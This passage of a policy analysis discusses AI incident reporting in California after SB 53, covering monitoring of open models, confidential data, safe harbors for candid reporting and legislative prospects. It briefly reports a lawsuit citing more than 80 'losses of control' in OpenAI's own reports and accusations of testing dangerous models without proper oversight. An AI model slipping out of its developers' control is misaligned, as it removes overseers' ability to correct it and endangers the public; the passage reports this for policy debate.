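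Volunteers who publish open models could not meet a duty to monitor downstream use, but they could report what they learn, such as a user's warning that the model had helped with an attack. Most of the monitoring duty belongs with the cloud companies that run open models for paying customers.

### Confidential data and legal protection

Both methods from finance require companies to share sensitive information. A root cause may be a flaw that other attackers could use, and measuring harmful conversations requires a person or program to read them. A regulator can check a rate without seeing the conversations if it has weekly counts and enough access for an auditor to test how the company produced them. Gomez and Machado suggest starting with combined figures from several developers, which would require less data-sharing than a full system. Combined figures could show that a harm was increasing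 across the industry but not which company was responsible, so they would be more useful for warnings than for enforcement.

Reports under SB 53 are already confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but that does not protect a company from the state itself. The figure in California's lawsuit, more than 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI's own reports. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise the company to define "loss of control" as narrowly as possible.

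Kara would therefore test safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar suggestion earlier. It also proposed that developers who voluntarily join a reporting framework pay a kind of bond in advance, which they would get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

The California case shows how hard it would be to set the limits of a safe harbor. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a prompt report had protected the company from that claim, it could have gained immunity for careless testing just by filing a short document. Protecting only the report, not the conduct it describes, would avoid this but give companies less reason to be candid. Trying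 a safe harbor for a limited period, as Kara suggests, would show whether companies report more under the narrow version.

### What legislators may accept

California's legislators have preferred weaker rules before. A California Assembly analysis described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch" approach that relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Legislators also have an economic reason to be cautious about regulating AI. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that AI-related companies brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

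Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but now favors some of its measures, including an emergency shutdown. OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

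A California bill that follows the November report closely would leave out much of what an exposure threshold is meant to cover. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will find it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true, but an auditor who examines a frontier model before release will not see a benefits agency's mistakes, and neither the agency nor its supplier would have to report them under the bill.
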